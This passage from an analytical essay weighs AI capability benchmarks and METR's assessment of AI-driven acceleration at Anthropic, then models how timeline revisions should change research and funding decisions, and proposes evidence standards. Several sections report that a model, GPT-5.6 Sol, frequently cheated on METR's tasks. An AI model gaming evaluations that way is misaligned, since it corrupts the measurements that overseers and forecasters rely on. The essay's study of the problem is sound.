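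People then choose which results to pass on. After METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described a "weekend brouhaha" on X, even though METR had warned that measurements at that level were noisy. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus pointed to two less alarming results. METR's chart for 80% success had the same general shape but much shorter horizons, and Mythos was not far off the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier that spring, Lee thought the score for Opus 4.6 had contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating, although nobody knew whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

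Someone who follows AI through social media sees a sample of results that other people found exciting or frightening. For a reader who mostly follows sceptics, the sample can be biased toward reassuring results. In both cases, the remedy is to look up results that didn't spread, such as the same model's scores on other tests.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, led the AI Futures Project to its biggest revision. METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

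The main published measurement is the growth of Anthropic's internal index. 凤凰网 reproduces a chart showing that the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is the 1.9-fold speed-up in the headlines. METR's overall estimate of about 2 compares Anthropic's current progress on well-specified tasks with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate already takes the index into account, so a forecaster who counts 1.9 and 2 as separate findings uses the same evidence twice.

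METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast, because 80% of a 100% increase is 80%. The same calculation for a 1.9-fold speed-up gives about 1.7, the AI Futures Project's figure.

Other readings of the evidence mostly give a smaller speed-up. Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's point that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. Bigger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the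 earlier estimate of 1.7, which excluded the newest unreleased models, came from the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model.

| Reading | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| Anthropic's index, as reported with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| Allowing for a one-off jump with Mythos (Ord) | 1.4 | Rodriguez |
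| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | Infobae |

Rodriguez reports that almost every version of METR's analysis still gave a result near 2, so the 1.1 is an outlier. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Ord's argument therefore weakens the public evidence but doesn't refute METR's conclusion.

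The comparison with other companies matters because Anthropic may have been catching up. In April, Naam argued that Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's on the Epoch index to slightly ahead, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. Thezvi preferred to compare Claude with earlier Claudes, since the new model would have the same weaknesses on these tests as the old ones. That comparison is a good way to measure a change at Anthropic but a poor basis for predicting the next year, because a company can't keep catching up once it is in front. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catch-up explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result. According to Rodriguez, he ended up convinced by METR.

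The speed-up also depends on the starting rate. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, growth of 29 points a year is a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress while many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's pace, we would expect a larger increase there. OpenAI's result doesn't contradict a doubling at Anthropic, but it is a good reason not to apply METR's figure to the whole industry.

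### What people had expected

Lifland and colleagues called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected". METR had not expected it either. It explained that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. By Rodriguez's account, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

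Thezvi made only minor changes to his forecast, having already made the major ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Someone who had read that, and then the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, had little reason to be shocked by 1.9.

Big and small revisions can both be reasonable responses to this report. Suppose that if AI was already speeding up research strongly, METR's finding was ten times as likely as it would be otherwise. Someone who had put the chance of such a speedup at 10% should move to 53%, and someone who had put it at 90% should move to 99%. Thezvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the revisions were overdue. That seems fair for anyone who had ignored the companies' published figures, though people also had good reason to trust an outside group more than a company's account of itself.

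The shrinkage formula would have barely changed Greenblatt's forecast, although he revised it a lot. Suppose his range of 1.15 to 1.3 and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 were each equally likely to contain the true value. His range is so narrow that the formula gives METR's estimate a weight of only 2%, which would raise his central estimate from 1.22 to 1.24. If his range had been as wide as METR's on a logarithmic scale, the formula would have raised it to about 1.6. So his large revision makes sense only if the result also convinced him that his original range had been far too narrow, or that his reasons for it were wrong. A forecaster who applies the formula with an overconfident prior will give nearly all new results too little weight.

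This example is rough because Thezvi reports Greenblatt's range without quoting him, and the range may refer only to the speed-up from AI. In that case, it should be compared with METR's 1.8 for AI alone instead of 2. Even 1.8 is well above his range. But if Ord's 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and Greenblatt's original forecast was roughly correct.

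### Could rising spending explain it?

*The Real World vs the Graphs* summarises a different explanation by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

Scores on Anthropic's index should rise faster if AI is doing more of the research, but also if the company is spending much more on research. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, however steep the graph is. A steeper rise is evidence that something changed, but forecasters need other evidence to find the cause.

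METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible for the acceleration in late 2025, though Anthropic redacted the specific evidence. Training compute is also only one input. A company can spend more on experiments, data, staff and running its AI agents. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic's account of Mythos supports a role for people early on. In April, after interviewing the staff involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

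The two explanations also overlap, since money spent on running AI agents is both a rising input and a form of AI assistance. But they imply different forecasts. A speed-up that depends on ever-faster spending growth should fade when that growth slows. If instead AI makes each dollar of research more productive, and better AI makes it more productive again, the speed-up could continue or grow. The next year or two should test this much better than the current graph does, particularly if spending growth slows. For now, METR's 80% figure deserves much less confidence than its finding that progress sped up.

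### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous, but it doesn't make the hidden evidence any more convincing to an outsider.

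An outsider who can't read the redacted evidence has to treat METR's conclusion as testimony. The likelihood ratio is the chance that METR would report a doubling if there was one, divided by the chance that it would report a doubling if there was only a small speed-up. If those chances are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4. The outsider's ratio would still be 4 even if the redacted evidence were overwhelming to someone who had read it, because the ratio depends on how often a careful team gets such a question wrong.

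There are good reasons to put the chance of a false alarm fairly low. METR did not expect the conclusion it reached. It accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free computing, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, by concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That report described a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold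 in its safety policy.

Other facts should make an outsider more cautious. The Indian Express reports that METR described its flow of information as "relatively narrow" and that a small number of its data requests were denied. METR can't do this work without companies' cooperation. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but some staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports disagreement within METR's team.

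It is harder to tell which way Anthropic would have wanted the number to go. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear of rapid progress. But a doubling of its pace would trigger commitments under its safety policy.

### Discard, discount or rely on it

Even if METR's time horizon is flawed, its results clearly carry some information. It separates the models of 2023 from those of 2025 by a wide margin, and forecasters who extended its trend in spring 2026 did well in predicting the autumn's longest horizon. Some people would still discard a flawed measure, and objections like Witkin's to METR's human baselines can lead to that conclusion. In Bayesian terms, discarding a measure means giving every result a likelihood ratio of 1, as if the measure would have produced the same results whatever the truth was.

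Some individual figures should be discarded. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that it is nearly useless for forecasting. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are not much better. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it sped them up about 12 times on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

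People may also discount a vivid number less than they intend to once they have heard it, which is a practical argument for ignoring more results than the mathematics requires. Someone who can't find a result's uncertainty interval or assumptions probably loses little by ignoring the result until they can.

Discounting is the better general policy, but shrinking an estimate towards a trend corrects only for noise, not for bias. If tidy tasks make every measured horizon too long for real work, the forecaster needs to lower the estimate, and a trend based on the same tasks has the same bias. Forecasters may also be tempted to choose the discount after seeing the result, and to choose a large one if the result is unwelcome. They can avoid this by writing down the prediction and both standard deviations beforehand.

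Repeated surprises in the same direction should eventually move the trend itself. If errors were independent, three results in a row would all exceed the prediction by chance one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. A forecaster who shrinks each result towards a fixed trend will fall further and further behind.

Others rely on a flawed measure because it is the best available. That was a good argument for using the time horizon in 2025, when, as Second Thoughts pointed out, no other scale covered both old and new models. But the best available measure can still be imprecise, so people who rely on it should leave a wide margin for error.

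The best measure also depends on the question, and the alternatives to METR's time horizon have improved since 2025. The horizon is still among the best measures of the long-run trend on checkable software tasks. OpenAI's records of its researchers' requests are more direct evidence of how reliably AI does real research work, even though an AI classifier judges success.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress is the best available because nobody else has had comparable access. Most of the readings that outsiders can check fall between 1.4 and 1.9, and the redacted evidence moved METR towards the top of that range or slightly above it. An outsider might reasonably settle on about 1.7 and keep METR's full range of 1.3 to 3. If 80% of that acceleration comes from AI, then AI makes Anthropic's progress nearly 1.6 times as fast. That is a substantial speed-up, but using 1.6 instead of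 1.8 in a timelines model gives a later date, and the evidence can't yet rule out either figure.

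## Deciding whether a changed forecast should change research priorities

Someone who shortens their AI timeline after a result like METR's report on Anthropic has reason to change their plans only if the new forecast changes which available option is best, and often it doesn't.

Here is an invented example. A safety researcher has to choose between two projects. The quick one is worth 3 units if advanced AI arrives soon and 2 if it arrives late. The slow one is worth 5 if AI arrives late, but nothing if AI arrives soon, because the researcher won't finish in time. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the expected values are

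quick project = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

slow project = 0p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 5p

The two are equal when p is 50%.

| Chance of early arrival | Quick project | Slow project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.30 | 3.50 | Slow |
| 40% | 2.40 | 3.00 | Slow |
| 45% | 2.45 | 2.75 | Slow |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 | Tie |
| 55% | 2.55 | 2.25 | Quick |

A ten-point rise in the forecast should move a researcher from the slow project to the quick one if it goes from 45% to 55%, but not if it goes from 30% to 40%. The choice matters little near the break-even point, however. Staying with the slow project at 55% gives up only 0.3 units, while choosing the quick project at 30% gives up 1.2.

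The break-even point also depends on how much each project is worth. If the slow project were worth 8 units in the late case instead of 5, the researcher should prefer it as long as the chance of early arrival is below 67%. A reader of Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggested making a matrix of specific actions against specific timelines, and the example above is a small one. Filling in such a matrix may help a researcher more than refining p.

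One benchmark result rarely moves p by ten points. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives a forecast based on Ryan Greenblatt's views, with the chance of fully automated AI research rising from 25% by September 2028 to 50% by March 2031, an average of less than one point per month. In the earlier shrinkage example, a horizon twice as long as expected put a model two months ahead of the trend. Moving this whole forecast two months earlier would add less than two points to the chance of automation by a given date in that period. A revision of a year and a half, like Kokotajlo's in April 2026, would add about 15 points, enough to change many more plans.

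### Switching, hedging and waiting

The simple sum leaves out the time lost to switching projects and retraining, so two researchers with the same forecast can be right to work on different projects. If that loss is half a unit, a researcher on the slow project should switch only when p is above 58%, and one on the quick project should switch only when p is below 42%.

The break-even point is higher still if the slow project is already under way. Suppose the researcher is halfway through it and could now finish in time in half of the scenarios where AI arrives early. The project is then worth an average of 2.5 units across those early scenarios, and the break-even point rises to 86%, even before counting any losses from switching. The time already spent can't be recovered either way, but less work remains for the same reward.

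Large changes of direction can harm a researcher's career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who change discipline when applying for a doctorate are less likely to be admitted. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. Moving between two AI safety projects is usually a much smaller change, so it probably does less harm.

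Keeping the same research priorities can also be a mistake. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied the careers of more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists as deep learning displaced older methods. Scientists who stayed closer to their previous work published more, but after 2012 their work had less impact. The shift to deep learning is usually dated to a single benchmark result, the breakthrough score of the neural network AlexNet on the image-recognition test ImageNet.

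So one result can be a good reason to change research plans. But researchers could try AlexNet's method themselves, whereas a time horizon is only a reason to revise a forecast date. The study also covers a shift that turned out to be real, so it can't show how people fared when they followed a promising result that led nowhere.

A third project might be useful under either forecast. If it is worth 2.6 units whenever AI arrives, it is the best choice for any p between 48% and 60%. The researcher whose estimate of p rises from 45% to 55% should then choose it instead of the quick project.

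The researcher could also wait for better evidence. Suppose a new evaluation will indicate "early" or "late" and be right 70% of the time. For someone at 50%, an "early" result raises p to 70%, where the quick project is worth 2.7, and a "late" result lowers p to 30%, where the slow project is worth 3.5. The average is 3.1, compared with 2.5 for choosing now, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the project's value by less than about 19%. For someone at 25%, even an "early" result raises p to only 44%. They would choose the slow project after either result, so waiting has no value.

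In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that uncertainty about AI timelines probably won't clear up until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be left. Delaying a decision about research priorities therefore makes sense only if a particular result, expected by a particular date, could change that decision.

### When a whole field follows one number

A field shouldn't move as sharply as an individual, because the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose 100 researchers face the two invented projects, and the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. At a 45% chance of early arrival, the best split is 44 people on quick projects and 56 on slow ones. At 55%, the split reverses. Only 12 people should move, although each of the 100 would conclude from the individual calculation that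 they should.

At 55%, the field would produce a quarter less expected value than with the best split if all 100 worked on quick projects, but less than 1% less if nobody moved from the old split. A field that already spreads its effort therefore loses little by responding slowly to a modest change in the forecast, and would lose much more if everyone responded at once.

Researchers who all follow one number also make the same errors. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong project. If they judge independently, about 30 will be wrong, and the chance that more than half are wrong is below one in 10,000. If they all rely on the same measurement, there is a 30% chance that all 100 are wrong. Each researcher's own risk is 30% in both cases, so those who consider only their own decision won't notice the difference.

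METR's chart could easily give many people the same bias. When it came out, Todd, of 80,000 Hours, called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines. If its tasks are misleadingly tidy, consulting several people who rely on it won't reveal the bias.

Research on scientific communities gives some support to this worry. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) cites work showing that tightly connected groups with uniform methods amplify their earliest signals and settle on a path before adequately exploring alternatives. In Louis and Dubova's *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), simulated scientists ran experiments, built theories and copied parts of one another's theories. Communities that favoured the theories that looked most successful rejected bad explanations efficiently but missed better ones. The scientists could judge a theory only on data they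 had already collected, and they consistently overrated their own theories. AI forecasters have a similar problem when they judge progress on the kinds of tasks that evaluators already know how to score.

These are simulations, and copying a theory is different from adopting a forecast. According to *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), modelling work suggests that less connected communities are more likely to reach the truth but take longer. If AI might arrive in two years, a field can't spend ten years letting every hypothesis develop. A quicker safeguard is for forecasters to publish the view they held before deferring to anyone else, so that others can tell how many judgments are independent.

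### Why early scenarios might deserve extra weight

Even someone who thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon may have good reasons to prepare for that case first. Each person's contribution matters more if AI arrives soon, because few people will have had time to work on the risks. If it arrives later, governments and many new researchers will probably have joined in. Early scenarios are also easier to plan for, because we can guess which companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved. And people who prepare for an early arrival can usually change course if AI takes longer, while those who prepare for a late one may have no time left if it comes early.

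In the invented example, suppose these advantages make work in the early scenario count *m* times as much. The break-even chance becomes 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 3, it falls from 50% to 25%, so the researcher should now choose the quick project at either 30% or 40%. A disagreement about this multiplier can easily matter more than a disagreement about METR's latest result. The researcher must count the advantages only once, though, since the original 3 units may already include them.

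Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives a reason to focus on longer timelines. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Taylor estimates that this future would be 29% more valuable if full automation of AI research came by 2035 instead of 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54%, mainly because a slower transition carries less risk of a few people seizing power. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more in that scenario.

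MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well pass this test. They are less convinced about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, and suggest that funders focus on dates closer to 2035. They tentatively favour even later dates for work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover. The distinction between workers and funders seems sound, but the percentages are fragile, because the two admit that estimates made on a different day could have reversed the ranking of the timelines.

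### Why slow work can still be worth starting

Slow projects lose less value to short timelines than people tend to assume. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without the risk of transformative AI arriving first.

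On the forecast based on Greenblatt's views, the chance of fully automated AI research within five years is about 50%, so the book keeps only half its expected value. If the author's best alternative would deliver its value immediately, the book is the better choice under Ord's forecast if its value without automation would be at least 1.25 times that of the alternative. Under the other forecast, it must be at least twice as valuable. Despite the large difference in dates, the choice of forecast changes the decision only for authors whose book falls between those figures. An author who put the five-year chance at 80% would need a book worth five times the alternative, so a revision that large would rule out many more slow projects.

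In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says some slow projects would have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives, which outweighs a loss of 20% or even 50%. This holds when such projects exist, but people are often too optimistic about their own. Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling foolish later. Someone whose five-year project becomes useless in year three will regret it, but it may still have been the best choice given what they knew.

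Some slow work is valuable because it increases what people can do later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argued that specific research on a distant danger can easily address the wrong problem and might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Recruiting people, gaining skills and correcting a field's direction are worth more when done early. In 2014, the median expert forecast for human-level AI in one survey was 2040, 26 years away. Ord's current median for transformative AI is 12 years away. The milestones differ, but by his argument the balance should have moved a long way towards direct work since 2014, mostly because time has passed.

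Ord wants the field as a whole to cover every plausible date, without everyone hedging individually. If it does, he thinks people who are well placed to achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. This advice fits the square-root example well, but somebody has to keep track of what the whole field is doing, and Ord isn't sure whether the people working on AI risk are hedging against early AI or betting on it.

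### A degree or a job

*Timelines to what?* considers a two-year master's in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028. After graduating, the student would have 40% more impact per year until the end of 2036, and no extra impact after that. If the only deadline is the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it are equally good, because five years at 1.4 times the usual impact equal seven years of ordinary work.

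The post then replaces the deadline with the share of important decisions about AI that will fall in each period, using rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed. It also weights work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after the extra weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
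| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

In the first column of figures, the student gives up 15 points by studying and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is better by 3 points. In the second, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so starting work immediately is better by about 27.

The answer changes if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work from 2029 to 2036. The multiplier of 3 comes from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says it could be totally wrong. But the multiplier only has to exceed 1.2, so someone who accepts even a mild version of the case for short timelines should probably start work. Without any multiplier, moving just over two points of importance from 2029–2036 to the years before 2029 would also reverse the answer, but the two options would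 then be almost equally good.

The same arithmetic applies to a two-year doctorate. A student who started a four-year doctorate in January 2027 would also miss half of the 2029–2032 period, so the degree would have to make them about 85% more effective without the multiplier, or nearly 180% with it. Someone who has already done two of the four years is in a much better position, because they need only two more years to get the whole benefit.

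### A benchmark or a new field

A funder who worries about correlated errors might spend the same money on either a better benchmark or training people and building a field. Suppose the benchmark would be worth 3 units whenever AI arrives, while field-building would be worth 1 unit at first and grow each year. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. If the value of field-building grew at 25%, it would overtake the benchmark's after just under five years; at 10%, it would take eleven and a half. The difference of about six and a half years is more than twice Lifland's three-year revision in November 2026, so the funder should probably study growth rates before worrying about the latest forecast.

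Field-building has had some notable successes. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But people remember the fields that grew, so a funder can't learn from this example how often such attempts fail.

The benchmark's value is uncertain as well. *measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay on LessWrong, raises the concern that the time-horizon graph has helped the case for investing in more powerful AI. It mentions a well-known venture capital firm that presented the graph as the most solid basis for such investment. A safety funder should weigh that possible harm against the benchmark's benefits, which depend on who needs the result and when. A harder test that takes two years to build may be very useful to a government deciding on regulation in 2029, but it will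 come too late for a student deciding whether to start a degree in January 2027.

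## What a result should have to show before anyone acts on it

How much proof a benchmark result needs depends on what someone plans to do with it. A journalist who repeats a wrong figure can print a correction, but a foundation that closes a ten-year training programme because of one may never get its staff back. Existing standards for AI evaluations mostly cover what evaluators should report, with less guidance on how to decide whether a result is good enough to act on.

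### Standards for reporting AI evaluations

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied ordinary statistics to AI test scores, which most people then published without a margin of error. He treated the questions on a test as a sample of all the questions it could have contained. He advised researchers to report a standard error with every score, compare models question by question, account for questions in related groups, and check beforehand that a test has enough questions.

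Related questions can greatly increase a benchmark score's margin of error. A model that scores 70% on 200 unrelated questions has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. If the questions come in 40 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), to about 11 points.

The number of questions needed to compare two models is often larger than people expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

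n = 7.84 · v / δ²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference between the models' results on one question. If the models get different results on a fifth of the questions, v is about 0.2, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,700 questions. With 228 tasks, the number in METR's January 2026 suite, and one attempt at each, the smallest difference that evaluators could reliably detect is about 8 points.

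Some of Miller's advice is now normal practice. METR resamples whole task families to account for related tasks, and publishes the resulting intervals. Machine-learning papers have to meet similar requirements. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which authors should explain how they calculated their error bars, which sources of variation the bars cover, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. With 100 measurements, the standard error is only a tenth of the standard deviation. Under the checklist, authors should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than 15 hours above the estimate, and a symmetric bar of that size would have included negative hours.

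Error bars don't show whether a test measures the right thing. In their construct-validity review, Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that designers define the ability they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and choose representative tasks. Designers should also check for contamination, study models' mistakes, and explain why the score supports their claims about the ability.

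*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a more detailed reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories and gives examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade developers' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three companies' model reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. A developer could meet every criterion and still have run a weak test, but an expert reader should then be able to see the weakness from the report.

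Full publication isn't always possible, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could itself be dangerous. Several developers already share more with national AI safety institutes than they publish. Having a competent outsider inspect the work can replace some public openness, though the public then has to trust the outsider.

### Grading evidence in medicine and climate science

Panels that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have a risk of bias, disagree with one another, have wide margins of error, or cover different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter. It also lowers the rating if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished,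 and it can raise the rating if the effect is very large.

All these problems have counterparts in AI evaluation. For example, a score on tidy programming tasks measures something different from the ability to automate research. GRADE panels also rate the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation, so they can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would probably die without it.

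The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses fixed meanings for words of probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. The panel also rates its confidence in findings on a five-level scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. An AI forecaster could use both scales to say that a milestone is likely by 2030, but with low confidence in that estimate.

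### A standard for four kinds of action

The standard in the table below combines these ideas, and no organisation has adopted it. The requirements are stricter for actions that are harder to reverse. They apply only when the action depends on the result, so someone who would fund a project regardless of the result doesn't need to check a benchmark first.

| | Mention the result | Revise a forecast | Redirect a grant or project | Make a commitment that is costly to reverse |
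|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty reporting | Interval, success rate and type of task | An interval that determines how far the forecast moves | The chance that the new plan is worse, allowing for bias | The same, with estimates from people who disagree |
| Sensitivity analysis | The evaluator's own warnings | The new date under several reasonable assumptions | The new plan is better under most reasonable assumptions | It is better, or fails cheaply, under nearly all of them |
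| Task audit | Any known faults | Checks for cheating, broken tasks and leaked answers | An outsider has read a sample of tasks and runs | A full independent audit of tasks and scoring |
| Replication | None | A companion result from another test | The finding holds on new tasks | An independent team confirms it with a different method |
| Openness of data | The original source | A published method | Outsiders can reanalyse the data, or an independent evaluator has inspected it | Both, with public reasons for withholding anything |

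A result shouldn't have to show much before someone mentions it. It would be fair to write that Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of METR's tasks that take a person five hours, though the task length at which it succeeds half the time could be anywhere from two to twenty hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* did better than most coverage. It explained the 50% success rate and reported that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. But it mentioned only the upper limit of the interval, which makes the uncertainty sound like a chance that the model is even better. It also took a caveat out of context, writing that the test covers only 14 samples, when the suite had 170 tasks and 14 was the number that take a person between one and four hours.

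Forecasters need to know how a result would change under other assumptions. METR's March 2026 analysis is a good example because it lists the main sources of uncertainty in one table, with the size of each effect. It also has a row for more complex models that its author had not explored thoroughly enough to present. A forecaster could add a column for the effect on the forecast date, since a change that moves the time horizon by a third may move the date by only two months.

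For a grant or project, the important number is the chance that the new plan is worse than the old one. A funder who would change plans only if the chance of early AI were above 50% should check how many reasonable assumptions keep the forecast above that level. The funder also has more at stake than someone revising a forecast on a website, and can afford to pay an expert to spend a few days reading the benchmark's tasks and the model's attempts at them.

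Before making a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as founding an institute, ending a research programme or passing a law, people should look for independent evidence, because several results from one task suite can share the same fault. They should also decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

Each person has to judge which level in the table fits their own decision. A two-year degree, for example, may be easy to abandon for a student with savings and nearly irreversible for one who needs a visa.

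### Applying the standard to three claims

| | Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 h 49 min | GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours | Horizons on checkable software tasks grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty reporting | Interval from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | Treatment of cheating matters more than sampling error | Doubling time of 166 to 240 days in the 2025 paper |
| Sensitivity analysis | Moderate changes under other methods | 71 hours, or over 270, if METR counts cheating differently | Growth survives every reasonable change; its rate varies |
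| Task audit | METR later removed or changed about a third of the tasks | METR found and disclosed frequent cheating | Growth continued after METR repaired the suite |
| Replication | 5 h 20 min on METR's overlapping new suite | None | Several suites; partial support from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI |
| Openness of data | Code and results public, most tasks private | METR published all three readings | Outsiders have reanalysed the results |
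| Strongest action supported | A small revision of a forecast | A mention, with all three readings | Redirecting a grant or project |

The figure for Opus 4.5 can support a small forecast revision because METR published its interval and method, and other tests also showed progress. But it doesn't justify redirecting a grant, because no independent team has reproduced it and its interval is wide enough to fit almost any plan.

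The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon fails sensitivity analysis because it depends on how cheating is counted, and nobody knows the right way to count it. More runs would not help. The finding that the model often cheats is much firmer. After checking a sample of the runs, a researcher who studies cheating detection could reasonably change a project because of that finding.

Exponential growth is by far the best supported of the three claims. Kinniment and colleagues published their November 2026 measurements with robustness checks and appendices on how they estimated task difficulty. The claim could justify moving money from short programming tests to longer ones, since the short tests will soon be useless. But it covers only work that a program can check, and it doesn't determine how growth will continue over the next ten doublings. A commitment that depends on AI doing research without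 human judgment needs further evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

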